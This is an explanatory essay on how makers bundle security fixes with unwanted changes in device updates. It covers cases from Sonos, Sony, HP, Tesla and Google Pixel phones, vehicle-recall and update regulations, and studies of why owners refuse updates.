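In January 2020 Sonos announced that in May it would stop updating its oldest products, including the original Connect amplifiers and the first Play:5 speaker. Some dated from 2006, but Sonos kept selling versions of them until 2015, according to Mason (2020) in *Sonos to stop updating old speakers*. Sonos said it had stretched these products to their technical limits, which is an ordinary reason for ending support.

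Sonos told customers that newer products would also "not receive software updates and new features" if they stayed connected to old ones after May. All the Sonos products in a house form one system, and at that time they all had to run the same software. A household with four recent speakers and one old one could stop playing music through all five together, replace the old one, or leave all five without updates.

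Sonos offered a 30% discount to owners who replaced an old product. To get it, they had to put the old product into "Recycle Mode", which permanently disabled it after 21 days.

Under the January plan, owners stood to lose security fixes because Sonos had only one kind of update, though the plan didn't force any new feature or advertisement on them. Ugo Vallauri, co-founder of the Restart Project, which promotes repair, complained to the security company Sophos about the "lack of separation between security updates and software updates". He accepted that no maker can improve a product forever, but wanted security updates to continue for as long as possible. In reply, Sonos said it would make critical bug fixes "where the computing hardware will allow". Sophos' *Sonos’s tone-deaf legacy product policy angers customers* noted that Sonos had no official policy telling owners what to expect.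 Sonos's licence agreement also disclaimed any duty to provide updates.

Sonos's chief executive apologised within days in *A letter from our CEO*, writing, "We did not get this right from the start" (Spence, 2020). He pledged that the old products would keep getting bug fixes and security patches for as long as possible, and said Sonos was working on a way to split a household's system in two.

That June, Sonos renamed its existing app and software S1 and introduced S2 for products with enough memory and processing power to run new features. According to Consumer Reports, Sonos would supply security patches for both. People who owned both old and new speakers could keep them all on S1 and get fixes without S2's new features. S1 was therefore a working fix-only track, and Sonos set it up within months of saying that all its products had to run the same software. Sonos also stopped requiring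 people to disable their old speakers to get the discount.

After the split, S1 and S2 speakers could not play together, and models introduced after April 2020 worked only with S2. Sonos has since solved much of the first problem for a later generation of ageing products. Sonos' *Legacy Product Update* lists twelve older S2 products that have received their own essential updates since August 2025, while newer speakers get new features. The two groups can play together even when they run different software versions. Sonos might not have managed this in 2020, when the oldest speakers were even more limited. But requiring every speaker in a house to run the same version was a design decision that Sonos was eventually able to change.

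### Lockouts described as security

A maker can also describe a restriction on the owner as a security measure. In March 2010 Sony announced that update 3.21 for the PlayStation 3 would remove a feature called "Install Other OS". The feature had let owners of earlier models install another operating system, usually Linux, and use the console as an ordinary computer. PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) gave "security concerns" as the reason, without describing any flaw.

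Sony told owners that the update was optional. But without it, they could no longer sign in to the PlayStation Network to play online, or play any game or Blu-ray disc that required version 3.21 or later. Owners who installed it lost access to everything stored in the console's Linux partition unless they had made a backup. Sony was making them choose between Linux and these other functions, though the console had come with both.

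According to OSnews, version 3.21 did little except remove the feature, which Sony had said only weeks earlier would stay. The update was therefore hardly a bundle, but owners who wanted to keep Linux also had to refuse every later update, including any that fixed security holes.

It also matters whom a "security" update protects. Sony did not say that strangers could attack consoles through Linux. It was probably more worried that owners could use Linux to get around the console's copy protection. If so, the update protected Sony and the game publishers from the owners, for whom it was not a security fix. A commenter under Sony's announcement reported that Amazon had given one European buyer a partial refund of £84. Owners in the US sued and Sony settled for $3.75 million, but it never restored the feature.

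The dispute over HP's printers has lasted longer, and the commercial motive is clearer. Many of the printers use a system called Dynamic Security, which checks the chip on an ink or toner cartridge and blocks the cartridge if the chip isn't HP's. HP changes the checks through firmware updates, so a rival cartridge that used to work may stop working.

HP gives three reasons for blocking cartridges with rivals' chips: protecting print quality, the printer's integrity and HP's intellectual property. The first is weak, because Dynamic Security accepts any ink in a refilled cartridge that still has its original HP chip. The second is stronger, because the chip exchanges data with the printer and an unknown one could conceivably be used to attack it. But the check blocks rivals' chips whether or not they are dangerous, and HP earns money when owners buy its cartridges instead, so despite its name,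 Dynamic Security is mostly a commercial change.

HP delivers its block on rival cartridges along with real security fixes. In January 2022, it published firmware that fixed a group of Wi-Fi flaws known as FragAttacks, which could let an attacker within wireless range obtain information (HP, 2022). HP rated the worst of them 6.5 out of 10. The bulletin does not mention cartridges, but HP says in its general instructions for updating printers that the firmware for models with Dynamic Security includes the block and will "block cartridges that previously worked". Owners of these models who used rival toner had to choose between leaving the Wi-Fi flaws unfixed and risking that their cartridges would stop working.

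HP can make firmware that doesn't block other companies' ink. For at least one older model, its support site offered people who use such ink an optional version that removes the block. HP announced this version next to a notice about a separate vulnerability.

#### What the lawsuits changed

The disputes began in September 2016, when some of HP's OfficeJet printers started rejecting rival cartridges. Many displayed a message that the cartridge was damaged, which Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, said was untrue. HP had sold about 220,000 of these printers in Australia. The ACCC complained that HP had not told customers about the restriction when they bought the printer or when they downloaded the update.

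In the US, a class action over the 2016 block was settled in 2018. The settlement barred HP from reinstalling or reactivating Dynamic Security on printers covered by the case, according to the Saveri Law Firm, which represented the owners. In Europe, Euroconsumers (2023) announced that HP would set up a fund of up to $1.35 million for certain owners in Belgium, Italy, Spain and Portugal who said they had not known about the restriction.

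A second American class action followed an update in November 2020 that affected laser printers. The parties settled in October 2024, and a judge approved the deal in March 2025, as Slashdot's *HP Escapes Customer Payouts in Printer-Bricking Lawsuit Settlement* reported. News coverage emphasised that owners could now decline the updates. The exact terms, in HP's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), are narrower than that sounds:

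- The agreement covers 21 LaserJet models in the US. When HP notifies one of these printers of an update containing Dynamic Security, the owner must be able to accept or decline it.
- The notice must warn that the update will block cartridges that used to work.
- These duties last one year from the date the settlement takes effect, or four years for four of the models. HP can stop earlier if certain changes in its technology or in the law make the agreed warnings inaccurate.
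- Owners get no money from the settlement but keep the right to claim damages separately. HP admits no wrongdoing.

Most of these duties in the agreement begin with the words "continue to", so HP was largely promising to keep doing what it already did. HP agreed not to oppose payments of up to $725,000 to the owners' lawyers and $5,000 to each of the three plaintiffs. TechSpot reported the same amounts when the judge approved the deal. Unless an appeal delayed the start, the one-year promise ended in spring 2026 for 17 of the 21 models.

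The settlement also does not require HP to offer a firmware version with only the security fixes, so an owner who doesn't want the other changes has to decline the whole update. All 21 models belong to printer series in the FragAttacks bulletin, so actual security fixes were at stake. A better settlement for these owners would have required HP to supply the Wi-Fi patch without the cartridge block.

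The settlement also doesn't help owners who have already accepted an update. An owner of one of the 21 models, hey_its_bob, asked on HP's support forum how to return to older firmware so that a rival cartridge would work. One HP employee replied that the company didn't support downgrading, and another said it was impossible. They suggested turning off two cartridge settings, which he had already done, and then a factory reset.

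Other printer makers besides HP have drawn such complaints. *Should You Update Your Printer's Firmware?* (Ortiz, November 2026) describes owners of Brother and Canon printers who could not use rival or refilled cartridges, and an Epson owner who solved a similar problem by going back to older firmware. Ortiz suggests that people whose printers work fine may want to avoid updates, but that those with security problems should probably install them. That is sensible advice for a household trying to save on ink, but it leaves printers unpatched, and few owners can tell whether their printer has a security problem.

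### Changes that need no consent

The methods described so far require the owner to do something, even if only to press "agree". A maker that controls a product's servers can often change the product without any action by the owner.

Until March 2025, owners of three Echo models in the US could choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker turn speech into text itself and send Amazon only the text. Amazon emailed the setting's users that it would end on 28 March because new AI features for Alexa relied on processing in Amazon's data centres. From then on, their speakers sent Amazon the recordings. Amazon said that if an owner chose not to save recordings, it would delete each one after processing the request. Owners who objected could turn off the microphone or unplug the speaker, but they had no update to refuse. The change did not affect their access to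 security fixes.

In autumn 2025, Samsung instead used a software update to start showing advertisements on the door screens of some Family Hub refrigerators in the US. Owners who refused the update to avoid the advertisements would also have missed any fixes in it. But Samsung said that owners could turn the advertisements off in the settings. A working off switch can let owners install a fix without accepting the unwanted change bundled with it, as long as the maker keeps the switch.

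Some LG monitors brought unwanted software onto another company's product. They caused Windows to install a program called LG Monitor App Installer on the connected computer, and pop-up ads for McAfee's security software followed. Techdirt's *Lg stories* quotes a report by the technology site Ars Technica that this had been happening since at least 2024. Windows Update delivered the program as if it were part of a driver, the software that lets a computer work with a piece of equipment.

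Someone who finds an LG advertisement in the channel that also delivers security patches may turn the channel off and miss later patches. The report does not show that LG withheld a patch from anyone.

In 2026 Meta limited a feature that owners of its AI glasses already had. The feature, Conversation Focus, amplifies the voice of the person the wearer is talking to, which helps in a noisy room. Owners could use it for only three hours a month unless they bought a $19.99 subscription, according to Techdirt's *Subscription stories*, which draws on reporting by The Verge. Meta replied that most people would never reach the limit and that the subscription was for "power users".

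Usage limits make sense for AI features that run on the maker's servers, where every request costs the maker money. But an extra hour of Conversation Focus costs Meta almost nothing, because the chips in the glasses do all the processing. The feature kept working when The Verge's reporter turned off the internet connection. Meta may want to recover what it spent on developing the feature, but people who had already bought the glasses could reasonably have thought the price covered that. Three hours a month may be enough for someone who occasionally uses the feature in a restaurant, but a person with mild hearing loss could use them up in a weekend.

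### Which of these were true bundles

All the owners in these cases had reason to be annoyed, but a case counts as bundling only if owners who refused the change lost security fixes. The table shows which cases these are.

| Case | What the owner could do to refuse | Could the owner still get security fixes? |
|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3, 2010 | Stay on the old version and lose online play | No |
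| HP cartridge blocking | Decline the firmware | No, unless HP offered a version without the block |
| Sonos privacy statement, 2017 | Reject the statement | No |
| Sonos, January 2020 plan | Keep old and new speakers connected | Not under the original plan, but yes after Sonos changed it |
| Roku terms, 2024 | Stop using the television, or agree and post a letter | Yes, after agreeing and opting out by letter |
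| Echo voice recordings, 2025 | Stop using the microphone | Yes |
| Samsung refrigerators, 2025 | Turn off the advertisements | Yes |
| LG monitor software | Block the driver update | Yes, unless the owner blocked all updates |
| Meta glasses, 2026 | Nothing, except use the feature less | Yes |

The Sonos plan of January 2020 is unusual because the unwanted change was the loss of a connection between speakers. It is still a true bundle, since owners had to give up that connection to keep getting fixes.

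Releasing fixes separately would have solved most of the problem in the first four cases. An HP owner could have fixed the Wi-Fi flaws and kept using other companies' toner, and a Sonos owner could have patched a speaker without accepting the new terms. Separate releases would not have helped the owners of Meta's glasses, who could already get every fix. Their complaint is that the product now does less than it did when they bought it, which is a matter for consumer law.

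Separate security fixes don't protect owners from changes made on the servers either. The maker of the hypothetical speaker could release the security patch by itself and turn on the sponsored answers from its data centre the same night. An owner who installed only the patch would still hear the advertisements.

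## Safety recalls by software: Tesla cars and Pixel phones

In most of the cases so far, the maker alone decided what counted as a fix. Carmakers have less freedom. In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, and offer a free remedy. This procedure dates from a time when every remedy required a visit to a workshop. Software fixes can be less permanent than mechanical repairs, because drivers can sometimes switch them off from inside the car.

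### How a recall works over the air

A recall begins when the maker or NHTSA decides that a car has a safety defect or doesn't meet a federal safety standard. According to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), the maker then files a defect report that identifies the cars, summarises the danger and describes the planned remedy. It has 60 days to notify owners by first-class mail. If the remedy isn't ready by then, it sends an interim letter and a second one later. It reports how many cars it has fixed each quarter for the next eight quarters, then annually for three years.

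The same duties apply when the remedy is an over-the-air update, though the fix can arrive before the letter. Tesla began sending out its Autopilot recall software in December 2023 but didn't start mailing the letters until 10 February 2024. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has long objected to calling such updates recalls. In December 2024, NHTSA formally distinguished over-the-air recalls from in-person ones for the first time (Dealership Guy, 2024). The legal category matters more than the word, because a fix outside a recall comes with no defect report, no letter and no public count of repaired cars.

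These duties fall on the maker. Federal law doesn't require private owners to have recalled cars repaired, so they can ignore the letter or not install the update. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* tells owners they can install the Autopilot remedy "at their convenience".

Tesla owners can't install the recall remedy by itself. It first arrived in software version 2023.44.30, which was also Tesla's holiday release and added custom locking sounds and a podcast app. Some drivers would have wanted the new features but resented the safety fix because it made monitoring stricter.

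### More cars get the fix

NHTSA measures a recall's success with this formula:

completion rate = cars remedied ÷ (cars recalled − cars exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

To compare recalls fairly, the analysis uses the figure from the fifth quarterly report. That figure averaged 62.1% for recalls issued by the major carmakers from 2018 to 2022, weighted by the number of cars in each recall. Tesla's recent recalls show how much the delivery method can matter.

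| Recall | Remedy | Cars recalled | Fixed by the fifth quarterly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major carmakers, 2018–2022 | Mixed | Many recalls | 62.1% |
| Tesla Autopilot controls, 2023 | Over the air | 2,031,220 | 98.4% |
| Tesla hood-latch detection, 2024 | Over the air | 1,849,638 | 98.9% |
| Tesla horn pads, 2025 | New part | 91 | 72.5% |

The Tesla percentages are calculated from counts in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* and *Recall Quarterly Report 25V172* (all 2026). Software recalls also start faster. By the first report, Tesla had fixed 89.7% of the cars in the Autopilot recall, compared with 19 of the 91 cars with the wrong horn pad. If the Autopilot recall had reached only the 62.1% average, about 770,000 cars would have remained unfixed at the fifth report, rather than about 32,000.

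Some of the gap has other causes. NHTSA found that completion also depends on the maker, the age of the oldest car in the recall and the delay before a remedy is available. A parts shortage can't delay a software fix. The horn recall is too small to prove much, and the 62.1% average combines software and workshop repairs. Makers also supply the counts, which NHTSA says it can't verify. Tesla's report for the Autopilot recall lists no cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe of two million cars, some built in 2012. A few thousand of the 23,728 cars still unfixed at the end of 2025 may well have been scrapped.

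Even so, the difference is too large for these caveats to explain. NHTSA officials told the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that they were seeing a growing number of recalls that manufacturers could carry out over the air.

A high completion rate shows only that the software reached the cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, owns its fleet and can update every car without asking anyone. On 17 November 2025, it finished installing a fix for cars that drove past stopped school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation into that fix in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the installation was finished. Perhaps for this reason, NHTSA counts every recall with an over-the-air remedy as "high risk" when it decides which recalls to watch closely.

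### The Autopilot recall

Autopilot is a driver-assistance system made up of Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages the car's speed and its distance from the car in front, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over.

NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. By the end it had reviewed 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains that it set aside 489 of them, because the data were too thin, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. The other 467 fell into three groups:

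- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. Thirteen of these were fatal, and 14 people died.
- In 145, the car lost its grip, often on a wet road, and left its lane.
- In 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer by moving the wheel, apparently without meaning to, and the car left the road.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for five seconds or more in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes for which NHTSA could work this out, and for more than ten seconds in 19. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for paying attention, so NHTSA concluded that the requirements were too weak. It also criticised the steering. In the competing systems it tested, lane-keeping paused when the driver nudged the wheel and then resumed. Autopilot resisted the nudge and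 then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from steering at all.

The crash counts don't show how Autopilot compares with ordinary driving or with other companies' systems. Tesla doesn't learn of every crash, and NHTSA said it had not relied on a simple comparison of rates.

Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December 2023 for every car it had built with Autosteer. It did so "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), in order to resolve the investigation. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* called the result a compromise, since it consisted mostly of mild increases in alerts. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

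1. A new option lets drivers turn Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this option on, moving the wheel cancels the cruise control as well as Autosteer.
2. Off the highway, the car demands more attention as it approaches traffic lights and stop signs.
3. The car checks the driver more closely just after Autopilot comes on.
4. Drivers who repeatedly ignore the warnings lose Autopilot for a week.
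5. On the Model 3 and Model Y, the warnings are larger and higher on the screen.

The first change addresses a real danger, though it sounds like a convenience. Under the two-pull setting, moving the wheel switched off Autosteer but left the cruise control on. The car kept its speed and felt much the same, even though nobody was steering it. NHTSA calls this "mode confusion". If the cruise control cuts out too, the car slows noticeably and the driver realises that something has changed.

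### The query about the remedy

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot and opened a "recall query", RQ24009, to investigate whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software, none with a reported injury. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved lost traction and five happened after the driver accidentally cancelled Autosteer.

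Twenty crashes among about two million cars in just over four months can't show whether the remedy failed, because nobody outside Tesla knew how far those cars had driven on Autopilot or how many would have crashed without the remedy. NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing figures, including weekly mileage with and without the remedy. In a more direct early test, NHTSA's engineers covered the cabin camera and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

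NHTSA also objected to the choice Tesla had given owners. The single-pull option was off by default on cars that received the remedy as an update, so owners had to find it in a menu. They could also switch it off again, even while driving. This option was the part of the remedy meant to prevent accidental cancelling, which had caused 111 of the earlier crashes. NHTSA told Tesla to explain why it let owners go back to the two-pull setting and why it hadn't made the single pull the default. It also asked how many cars had the option switched on each week. The completion rate didn't show this, because Tesla could report a car as remedied even if its owner had never opened the menu.

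There is a reasonable case for leaving the setting off, but it supports giving drivers clear notice and some practice rather than hiding the option in a menu. Some of these drivers had used two pulls for years, and many were used to steering around something while the cruise control stayed on. If Tesla had changed that overnight, a car that suddenly slowed when its driver touched the wheel might have surprised both that driver and the driver behind. But the crashes also affected people who had never agreed to the owner's choice of settings.

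NHTSA treated an owner's ability to undo a safety fix as a possible defect in the fix, though it did not rule that this ability made the remedy inadequate. If other regulators took the same view, a maker that let owners reverse its fixes could be investigated, which would be a strong reason not to offer the choice.

Like owners, Tesla could alter the remedy. It had changed the sensitivity of the third item, the closer checks after Autopilot comes on, since releasing it. NHTSA listed this change under "remedy permanence", next to the opt-in setting, and asked why Tesla had made it. A maker can weaken an over-the-air fix as easily as it delivered it, and an owner may never notice.

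Tesla had also released two relevant updates outside the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes on wet roads, and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in lanes that force the driver to turn. NHTSA had raised both problems with Tesla before the recall, and asked why the recall didn't include these updates. Teslarati's *NHTSA wants Tesla to explain why it improved Autopilot safety* describes a similar complaint in an earlier NHTSA letter, about another Autopilot safety improvement that Tesla had released without a recall. Owners probably benefited from getting these fixes quickly, but the public had no count of how many cars had them, and NHTSA had no defect report to hold Tesla to.

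Stricter settings might not have kept drivers attentive either. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, told Fortune (2024) that people have little to think about once a car takes over the steering. She said a driver can face the road while their mind is somewhere else.

The query was apparently still open in October 2025, when CBT News listed Autopilot among the Tesla systems under investigation. It is unclear whether NHTSA has closed it since. Such queries can take years. Another, about a recall for loss of power braking and steering assistance, ran from February 2024 to May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026).

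NHTSA has meanwhile closed several other Tesla investigations. In June 2026 it ended one into steering failures on about 376,000 cars because a recall had resolved the problem, as IT之家's *美国结束37.6万辆特斯拉转向调查，召回后问题解决* (2026) reported. That recall was also delivered over the air. The steering fix worked without drivers' cooperation, whereas the Autopilot remedy had to change their behavior, and they could work around it.

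### Tesla updates that took something away

Some Tesla updates made cars worse for their owners. In May 2019, after parked Model S cars had caught fire in Shanghai and Hong Kong, Tesla updated how Model S and Model X batteries charged and managed heat. Tesla said it did this out of caution, to protect the batteries and make them last longer. Some owners of older cars then found that their cars had less range or took longer to fast-charge.

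David Rasmussen, a Model S owner in California, sued that August. Filings in the case show that Tesla had lowered the maximum battery voltage on 1,743 cars, by about 10% for three months and then by about 7% for seven more months. An update in March 2020 let the voltage recover gradually as people drove. In 2021 Tesla agreed to settle for $1.5 million, which gave each affected owner $625.

In Norway, about 30 owners took a similar complaint to a conciliation board, which handles civil disputes before they reach a court. In 2021 the board awarded each of them 136,000 kroner, then about $16,000. Tesla had not replied to the claim, so the board never tested the company's technical explanation, and Tesla could still take the dispute to court. The difference between the two sums is therefore weak evidence of what the lost range was worth.

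Tesla delivered the battery change in its regular software updates, along with other fixes and features, so owners who wanted to keep their range had to refuse the entire update and every later one. It remains uncertain whether the change was itself a safety fix. A lawyer for the owners petitioned NHTSA to investigate, arguing that Tesla was using updates to cover up a fire risk, but NHTSA denied the petition in 2021. Without a recall, Tesla never had to file a defect report explaining what was wrong with the batteries or why less range was the remedy.

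Tesla's recent commercial changes to Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, its more capable driver-assistance package, are different because they affect what people can buy. In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autosteer as standard on new cars in the US and Canada, leaving buyers with only the cruise control. In February it stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a single payment, so new customers could get it only by subscription, at $99 a month in the US. Tesla didn't remove Autosteer from cars whose owners already had it, and nobody had to accept the new prices to get a fix.

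Owners who had already paid for Full Self-Driving have another complaint, about an ability Tesla never delivered rather than one an update removed. In April 2026 Musk acknowledged that millions of cars built from early 2019 to early 2023 lack the hardware to drive without supervision. Many of their owners had paid thousands of dollars for that ability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026).

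An earlier case comes closer to a product losing a paid feature, though Tesla did not bundle the removal with any fix. In 2020 the buyer of a used Model S discovered that Tesla had remotely removed driver-assistance features that the dealer had advertised with the car. Tesla initially told him he would have to pay for them, then restored them after press coverage and blamed a miscommunication.

### Google's battery update for the Pixel 4a

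Google gave owners of the Pixel 4a, a phone it launched in 2020, much less choice than Tesla gave its drivers. In January 2025 it sent the phone an update that limited how far certain batteries could charge. Google said the update would improve battery stability and warned that some owners would get less time between charges. The reason was clearer in an Australian recall notice, which said the battery could overheat and cause a fire or burns. Some owners reported losing about half their battery life.

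The update installed automatically, and Google offered no setting to decline it. An owner could have avoided it by keeping the phone offline, but few had reason to, since Google had ended regular updates for the model in 2023. Google also removed older versions of the phone's software from its public download page, so even owners who knew how to undo the update by reinstalling one had to find a copy elsewhere.

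Google offered owners of affected phones a choice of a free battery replacement, $50, or $100 off a new Pixel, and gave them a year to claim. The new battery was the best option because it removed the danger and restored the lost capacity. The $50 was poor compensation for a phone that had cost $349 and might now need recharging by midday.

That July, Google did much the same with some Pixel 6a phones. It reduced their battery capacity after 400 charging cycles and offered owners a free battery replacement, $100 in cash, or $150 towards another Pixel.

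The Pixel 4a update lowered the battery's charging limit, which makes the battery less likely to overheat but also reduces how much energy it can store. Google doesn't seem to have bundled anything unrelated with this fix. Because the lower limit itself caused the loss of capacity, a separate fix-only version would have caused the same loss, and only a new battery could have avoided it.

Google had a good reason to make the update compulsory. A burning phone endangers everyone in the building, and an owner who prefers longer battery life may not know how great the risk is. But the owner loses battery life because of a fault in Google's product, so compulsion is much easier to defend when the maker explains the danger plainly and offers a full repair. Google offered the repair, though not everywhere, and was vague about the danger.

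### What vehicle rules require before an update

United Nations Regulation No. 156 sets rules for software updates in vehicles. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024, and Japan and other countries also use it, but the United States does not. Before releasing an update, the maker has to assess whether it affects the car's safety or any feature that regulators approved. It must also be able to tell the user, before the update runs:

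- what the update is for
- how it changes the vehicle's functions
- how long it should take
- which functions won't work in the meantime.

If an update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to return to its earlier software or enter a safe state.

The regulation entitles owners to information about an update but doesn't let them refuse it. It requires a rollback only after a failed update, so it doesn't help an owner whose update installed correctly but shortened the car's range. However, it would have required Tesla to tell Model S owners in advance about any reduction in battery performance.

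China's mandatory standard GB 44496-2024, which has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026, follows the UN regulation closely but also requires the user's confirmation before an over-the-air update runs. A February 2025 notice from the industry ministry and the market regulator requires carmakers to file updates with the authorities before sending them out, and forbids them to use updates to conceal defects or avoid responsibility for them. NHTSA raised a similar concern when it asked why two of Tesla's updates weren't part of the recall, but Chinese regulators can look at an update before any car has it.

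Neither the UN regulation nor the Chinese standard requires a carmaker to offer a safety fix without the new features packaged with it. Although a driver in Shanghai can refuse to confirm an update, these rules don't entitle the driver to install only the safety fix.

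## How owners respond to bundled updates, and who bears the risk

An owner who refuses a bundled update also misses the security fix, which may harm other people. Researchers have asked owners about these refusals for more than a decade, but have rarely been able to observe how those owners' products behaved afterward.

### What owners say

In *Betrayed by Updates*, Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014) interviewed 37 Windows 7 users without technical training, all graduate students at Michigan State University. In interviews of about an hour, participants discussed hypothetical situations, such as a browser restart prompt in the middle of a task, and recalled what they had done in real ones. They gave three main reasons for avoiding updates. Some feared surprise changes to a program's appearance, some couldn't tell whether an update was worth the trouble, and some saw no point in changing a program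 that worked.

Version 11 of iTunes, Apple's media player, was very unpopular with the 37 participants because it removed the sidebar people used to find their music. Some of those who disliked the new layout stopped installing iTunes updates. One woman refused them because an update had left her unable to manage an old iPod. None of the participants connected iTunes with security, although Apple had fixed 163 security flaws in the previous version, most of them in the part of the program that displays the store's web pages.

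Vaniea and colleagues call such updates "user cumulative" because people who decline one update to a program often decline later ones too. If owners of household products behave the same way, those who refuse a June update that adds sponsored answers to the hypothetical speaker could also refuse an October update that only fixes security. But the evidence comes from interviews at a single university, in which people recalled their experiences with updates to desktop programs.

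Haney and Furman (2023) surveyed 412 American smart home users, who overwhelmingly considered updates important and urgent. Their companion paper, *Consumer Perspectives on Loss of Support for Smart Home Devices*, reports that 90% agreed that updates matter for security devices such as cameras and locks, 86% for voice assistants and 77% for lighting. The participants came from a paid opt-in panel in April 2021, and all administered devices of at least two kinds, so they were probably keener on the technology than most households. The survey also measured opinions, not whether participants installed updates. According to *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), a paper on how people notice changes to AI models, smart home users in Haney's research often found update notices unclear and ran into compatibility problems.

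More recent surveys are smaller or less careful. *IoT Software Updates* (Veed, Daftary and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 52 people, recruited mostly through university and professional contacts. Of these, 62% preferred security updates to feature updates and 65% favoured automatic installation, but nearly all seem to have been thinking of their phones. In a poll by UserTesting, a company that sells customer research, 54% of Americans thought makers use updates to push them towards premium features or new devices, and only 20% said they install an update as soon as it appears.

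When the poll's respondents were asked what holds them back from updating, the most common answer was forgetting, at 23%. Separating fixes from features would not help these people, but 22% worried that the new version would be worse. Columbia Gorge News also reports that 15% feared unwanted AI features and 15% feared that an update would change their settings.

### What their machines did

*Out of the Loop* (Wash, Rader and colleagues, 2014) compared what 37 Windows users said with what their laptops had done. While one researcher interviewed each participant, another ran a script that copied the laptop's update settings and logs, which covered six months on average. The participants appear to be the same graduate students who complained about iTunes, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

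Most of the students were wrong about the update settings on their own laptops. Windows was set to install updates automatically on 31 of the 37 laptops, but 14 of those owners thought it only notified them about updates, and four thought they had turned automatic updates off. Two other students thought automatic updates were on when they were off.

The researchers could work out what 35 of the students wanted. For 14 of them, the laptop behaved as they intended. Another 12 had laptops that were more secure than they intended, often because Windows installed updates they would have put off, and nine had less secure laptops than they intended. Clearer settings would therefore have made nine people safer and 12 less safe. Wash and colleagues don't claim that these proportions apply to the wider public, and a sample of 37 students couldn't support that claim. But the logs are a good reason to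 distrust surveys in which people report refusing updates, because many of those people may already have the update.

Much larger counts suggest that the default setting matters a great deal. Wash and colleagues cite measurements of Windows XP, which made automatic installation the default in its second service pack, a large collection of updates. Only 5% of PCs still on the first service pack were fully up to date, compared with 90% of those on the second. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of automation, because anybody still on the first pack had skipped a major update. Individual programs have been patched more slowly. In one set of measurements, it took nearly 45 days for half the vulnerable copies of desktop programs to get a patch, and about a week for mobile apps.

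Comparable figures for speakers and televisions are scarce. *Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices* (2022) explains that researchers mostly can't see which software components a device contains or when the maker updates them. In the UserTesting poll, 46% of people said they hadn't updated their smart television or car infotainment system in six months. Based on the Windows logs, some of those products had probably updated themselves overnight.

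### Whether bundling causes refusal

These studies record bundling as a reason people give for refusing updates, but none isolates it as a cause. Someone who blames the iTunes layout might also have ignored a security-only update because they forgot or because the restart came at a bad time.

In *Update now or later?* (2020), Rajivan and colleagues gave participants a simulated job in which a rare attack could cause heavy losses. Participants could pay for a protective update immediately or remain exposed until it became free. Paying immediately was the best strategy, but people learned from experience to wait, and the update's price helped to predict how much they delayed. An advertisement bundled with an update could plausibly affect delay in the same way, but the experiment did not include advertisements.

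A maker could easily test the effect of bundling directly by offering a fix alone to a randomly chosen half of a product's owners and the same fix with a new feature to the other half, then counting the installations in each group. Apple did something close to this in April 2026, when it briefly let owners of newer iPhones install the iOS 18 fixes without moving to iOS 26. Apple should be able to tell from its records how many people who had been refusing the larger update installed the smaller one, although publicity about the DarkSword attacks would have raised the number.

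### Harm to other people

In February 2022, Haney, Acar and colleagues asked 401 Americans why they weren't worried about their smart home devices, or why they used them despite worrying. In response, 31% said that their data or devices weren't interesting enough to target (*Survey on Smart Home Users’ Security and Privacy Perceptions and Actions*, 2025). That might be a fair guess about burglars or blackmailers, but it is a poor guide to botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices under one operator's control. The operator wants the device's internet connection, no matter who owns the device.

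Aisuru, a botnet made up largely of home routers and cameras, is a recent example. On 24 October 2025 it sent 15.72 terabits of junk traffic per second to a single address in Australia. Microsoft, whose cloud service absorbed the attack, counted more than 500,000 source addresses. Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from such attacks, estimated that Aisuru controlled between one and four million devices. The owner of a hijacked camera might notice nothing, but the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that the traffic leaving hijacked devices in American homes was heavy enough to degrade service for other customers of the same internet providers.

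It is unclear how many devices in the Aisuru botnet had an available patch that their owners had refused. The botnet also spread through flaws that had no patch, and many cheap cameras never get updates. Aisuru is therefore good evidence that an insecure household product can harm strangers, but it doesn't show that unwanted features put those products at risk.

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw that WannaCry would exploit 59 days later, on 12 May. WannaCry spread between Windows computers without anyone clicking on anything, encrypting files and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, estimated that the trusts had to cancel more than 19,000 appointments for patients who had no say in when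 hospitals patched their computers.

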